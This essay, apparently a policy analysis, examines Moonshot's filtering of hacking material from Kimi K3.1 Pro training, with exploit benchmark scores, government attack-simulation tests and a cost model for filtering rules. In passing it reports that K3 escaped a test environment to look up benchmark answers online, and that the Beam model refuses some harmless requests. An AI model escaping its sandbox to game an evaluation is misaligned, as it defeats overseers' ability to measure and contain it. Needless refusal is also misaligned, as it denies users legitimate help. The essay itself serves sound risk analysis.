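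Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security material in the mid-training data, the text used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes this material as "naturally embedded" in the training, although someone must have written or collected the tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding work.

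Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code an attacker chooses. The table gives Moonshot's scores for its own models and two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
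| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced its gain over K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. The Indian Express noted at the launch that nobody outside the company had verified the results.

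The timing of the cuts may partly explain why the effect was small. K3's pretraining data presumably included a great deal about security, and K3.1 Pro inherited what K3 learned from it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine, a filter that started partway through training was about ten times less effective. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so a model that reasons well can work out an attack that wasn't in its training data. Moonshot's result is therefore a poor guide to how well a thorough filter could work from the start of pretraining.

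### Do customers leave?

Filtering doesn't seem to have severely weakened K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Maier warns that the closed models' scores are not directly comparable with K3.1 Pro's, since some come from public leaderboards or other companies' documents and others from Moonshot's own runs.

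K3.1 Pro also did well on Agent Arena, a public ranking that Moonshot doesn't run. The ranking uses signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands in real users' sessions to estimate how much better or worse than average a model does. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its net improvement over the average was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for K3.

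These comparisons don't show how much the filter reduced K3.1 Pro's performance, because they are with other models rather than with its own unfiltered version. For example, the extra training could have raised its coding scores by ten points while the filter lowered them by three. On Program Bench, another coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0%, and there is no way to tell whether the filter contributed to the gap. Moonshot could find out by testing the unfiltered version on ordinary programming tasks. Maier describes a comparison of the model with and without the filter, but it covers only exploits.

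Sales figures also wouldn't show whether filtering gives competitors an advantage, because a cheaper model could easily gain customers overall even if it lost some security work. Moonshot, for example, charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The alternatives to filtering also annoy customers. Moonshot AI reports in the footnotes to *Kimi K3* (2026) that 10% of the tasks in its in-house coding benchmark triggered the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in another coding test, and Moonshot thinks these may have lowered the model's score. Moonshot competes with both companies and doesn't explain what caused the fallbacks. Still, programmers whose work is often interrupted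 by security checks might prefer a model that knows less about hacking and never interrupts them, so filtering could help a developer compete with closed rivals.

Offensive knowledge can enter training data without a developer choosing to include it. Moonshot's model, for example, picked up hacking when it was trained on a broad range of coding data. Ben-Moshe expected developers to have little reason to keep such knowledge, since few legitimate customers use it. That may be right about customers, but developers still need an incentive to find the material and remove it, and a rival in a hurry can skip that work.

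Customers who work in the filtered subject are the most likely to leave. On the scores above, a company that tests other firms' networks has reason to choose DeepSeek's model over Moonshot's. Anthropic decided not to filter for weapons partly because of the same problem in biology.

### Do users become easier to attack?

A model that lacks security knowledge could harm users who never ask it about security. A commenter on *On excluding dangerous information from training* raised this concern about web software that nobody with security experience checks. If a model writes code with flaws that let a stranger run programs on the server, and people put that code online, criminals can add the server to their botnets, the networks of hijacked computers they use for further attacks.

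Ben-Moshe replied that writing safe code takes different knowledge from attacking it. A programmer should know the common vulnerabilities, which are often ordinary bugs. But a programmer doesn't need to know how an operating system randomizes memory addresses to hinder attackers, because that protection works without the programmer's involvement. Methods for bypassing such protections are no use to a programmer either.

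Ben-Moshe made the same point about the specific flaws found in the past few years. Knowing about them helps someone attack unpatched computers but doesn't help anyone write new code safely. Ben-Moshe also wondered whether examples of unsafe code teach a model to write more of it. One reader replied that the argument was convincing.

Ben-Moshe's argument is convincing for writing new code, which was the main use of coding models in 2023. Agents now also review old code, install updates and maintain servers. A hospital technician may need to know quickly whether a newly published flaw affects the scheduling system and is serious enough to justify switching it off. A filtered model could look up the flaw, but judging how easy it is to exploit takes some of the knowledge that Ben-Moshe would remove.

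How much defenders lose depends on whether a filter can separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. In the discussion of O'Brien's work, one commenter argued that models are much better at spotting insecure code than at building a working exploit, which takes many steps in the right order and often gives no sign of progress until the end. If so, a filter could remove the ability to build exploits and leave most of the ability to find flaws. Scores above 80% on Moonshot's test suggest that building exploits is no longer so hard for models, although the test supplies a hint. The same commenter pointed out that most attacks hit systems that nobody is seriously trying to secure. The owners of those systems gain little from a model that can find flaws, because they never use it to look for them.

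Moonshot's case for open weights is in tension with its filter. According to The Indian Express, the company argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. Those organisations presumably want a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. A closed model with special access for vetted defenders might serve some of them, but not a firm that has to keep its code on its own computers.

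If such a firm finds K3.1 Pro too weak at security work, it can also download DeepSeek's model for that work and keep K3.1 Pro for the rest. When an unfiltered rival is available, a filter hinders both attackers and defenders less.

A developer could test the insecure-code objection directly by having the filtered and unfiltered versions of its model write the same hundred web applications and asking outside experts to break into them. Ben-Moshe suggested starting with Meta's CyberSecEval, which includes a benchmark for secure code, but admitted not having checked it. Moonshot's exploit scores can't replace such a test, because a model that is bad at attacking software may still write secure code.

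### Do attackers go elsewhere?

An attacker gains from switching models only if the new one is better at attacks, and open models differ a lot in this ability. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

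| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 had been the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2 but far less capable than the best closed models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards off. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models. The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

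The security firm Irregular also found K3 more dependable than earlier open models over long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of what it had already achieved and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. However, K3's research into new vulnerabilities did not lead to a confirmed security impact.

Three months later, Moonshot reported an ExploitBench score of 74.7% for the filtered K3.1 Pro, more than twice what the institutes had measured for K3. The two tests may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The improvement was still very large after the filter removed a sixth of it.

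Whether an attacker who wants an open model would switch away from K3.1 Pro may depend on which benchmark they go by. DeepSeek's model scores higher on Moonshot's test of recent flaws, and switching to it would recover 4.7 of the 9.5 points lost to the filter, or about half. On ExploitBench, Moonshot lists no score for DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, so an attacker who went by that benchmark might stay with the filtered K3.1 Pro. The filter would then be doing some good, because the attacker would have preferred the unfiltered version and can't get it.

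Closed models are stronger than any of these. Moonshot lists ExploitBench scores of 83.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0% for Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But an attacker using a closed model has to get past the developer's detectors, and the developer can close the account.

Running a model this large is also an obstacle. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far more than a home computer can handle. An amateur would have to use somebody else's hosted copy, and the host could watch for abuse. A criminal group or a government could rent the machines, and these attackers are also the most able to fine-tune the missing knowledge back in.

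Any protection the filter gives will probably be brief. The British institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the leading open developer filtered perfectly and the others didn't filter at all, an attacker might only have to wait until another developer released a strong model.

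### Safety measure or marketing?

O'Brien thought it plausible to accuse Moonshot of safetywashing, or presenting a weak measure as a serious one. Headlines reported that Moonshot had curbed its model's hacking ability, but the released model solved 81% of the tasks. Moonshot also had reasons to want good publicity. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

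A critic who replied to O'Brien suspected a different trick, "openwashing", in which Moonshot would show off a strong model and then release weak weights under the same name. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as promised, and IT之家 and Metro Libre both give their size as 2.8 trillion parameters. That counts against the critic's prediction, but settling the question would require comparing the downloaded model with the hosted one.

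Maier is less critical of Moonshot and calls its comparison of results with and without the data rare and useful. That seems fair, since a company interested only in publicity could have announced that it removed the data and left out the number showing how little this achieved.

The principle behind the cuts deserves more criticism than the motive. Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it states that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro does trail them on ExploitBench, and others can check its score now that the weights are out. But Moonshot gives no ExploitBench score for the unfiltered version. If that version also trailed the closed models, Moonshot would have met its own standard without removing anything.

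The standard also loosens every time a closed developer releases a stronger model. In a year it might permit an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. And it equates a closed model behind detectors with one that anyone can download and modify, which understates the risk an open release adds.

### What other developers report

How easily attackers can switch to another model depends on how many other developers filter their training data, and few have described doing so for cybersecurity. OpenAI described its plans for cyber risks in December 2025, after its models' success rate in hacking contests had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists access controls, training that steers models away from harmful requests, detection systems and outside testers, but not the removal of training data. OpenAI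 was also testing Aardvark, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, which suggests one reason to keep cybersecurity knowledge in its models.

OpenAI filtered biology text for its open-weight gpt-oss models. But OpenAI and Anthropic can both rely on detectors for their closed models, and changing a detector is much quicker than training another model.

Developers of open models have more reason to filter, but Moonshot's account is unusual even among them. The developer Reflection emphasises refusals in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but it also doesn't comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. An attacker who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Beam's safety filtering doesn't cover hacking.

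Some developers may filter without announcing it. This secrecy is a problem because a developer who doesn't know that its rivals filter will assume that attackers can use the rivals' models instead.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let B be the harm that one developer's filter would prevent if no attacker switched to another model. Let s be the share of that benefit lost because some attackers do switch, and c the cost of the filter, including the work of filtering and any loss to legitimate users. The filter is worth its cost to society when

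B(1 − s) > c

Suppose B is 100 and c is 30, in any unit that can measure both harm and cost. Under the formula, the filter is worthwhile if s is below 1 − 30/100, or 0.7.

Suppose that without a common rule, 80 of every 100 attackers would find an unfiltered model that serves them just as well. Then s is 0.8, and the filter prevents 20 units of harm but causes 30 by weakening detection. Now suppose a rule makes most other developers filter too, and only 20 of every 100 attackers can still find such a model. Then s falls to 0.2, and the same filter prevents 80 units of harm and still causes 30.

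Filtering is less worthwhile for the developer than for society, because the developer pays the whole cost and receives little of the benefit. Suppose it gets 5% of the benefit, through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation, and without a common rule loses sales worth 10 to rivals that don't filter. Those lost sales hurt the developer but aren't a cost to society, since the rivals gain what it loses.

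| | Without a common rule | With a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of benefit lost to switching (s) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm prevented | 20 | 80 |
| Cost of the filter | 30 | 30 |
| **Net gain to society** | **−10** | **+50** |
| Developer's share of the benefit | 1 | 4 |
| Sales lost to rivals | 10 | 0 |
| **Net gain to the developer** | **−39** | **−26** |

With the rule in place, society gains 50 from this developer's filter, but the developer still loses 26 and would rather not comply. To change that, the rule needs a penalty worth more than 26, or filtering has to become cheaper. Ben-Moshe asked researchers to build a standard filtering tool that any developer could use. If shared tools cut the cost from 30 to 3, the developer would gain 1 under the rule and might filter willingly.

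A single developer that refuses to filter can undo much of this. When all the others filter, attackers gather on its model, so its refusal does far more harm than it would in a market full of unfiltered models.

Moonshot's scores allow a very rough estimate of s for an open model. If every attacker moved to DeepSeek's model, and harm were proportional to the score, s would be 4.7/9.5, or about 0.5. In the invented example, the filter would then be worth having even without a rule, because it would prevent 50 units of harm against a loss of 30. Attackers who switch models don't have to cancel the filter's benefit if the next-best model is worse than the one the developer held back. But the scores come from one internal test, and a slightly better DeepSeek release would push s to 1.

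### Rules that would bind everyone

China proposed something close to a common rule about a week before Moonshot's announcement. According to The Indian Express, the draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. It was still open for public comment when K3.1 Pro appeared.

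Moonshot, DeepSeek and the makers of GLM are all Chinese, so a single country's rule could cover every open model in Moonshot's comparison, which could greatly affect switching. A developer also can't publish weights at home without exporting them, so an export ban that covered such models would in effect ban their open release.

It isn't clear that the draft covers them. A general model that can write malware if asked may not count as malware-generation technology, and if it does, so might nearly every good coding model. The part about vulnerability discovery would also hamper the defenders Moonshot says it wants to help. A developer might respond by keeping its weights private instead of filtering, and Chinese rules wouldn't apply to American open models such as Beam.

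The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with training data more directly. It lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure for the most capable models, along with others such as monitoring requests and training models to refuse. Signing is voluntary, and the code doesn't specify what a developer should remove. A company that relies on detectors and never filters can still comply, so the code gives a developer little assurance that its rivals are filtering.

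A stricter rule requiring developers to remove certain material would not necessarily limit what their models can do. Moonshot removed security data at two stages of training, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still solves most of the tasks. A rule that limits what a released model can do would be harder to satisfy with minimal effort. The joint British and American tests of K3 suggest how outsiders could check compliance, though such tests would have to include fine-tuning.

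No rule can recall weights that have already been downloaded. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported K3's release in the summer, and K3.1 Pro followed in November. An attacker who dislikes the filtered models of 2027 can go back to K3.1 Pro, or to a stronger open model if one is released before then. The later a rule arrives, the less it can do to prevent attackers from switching.
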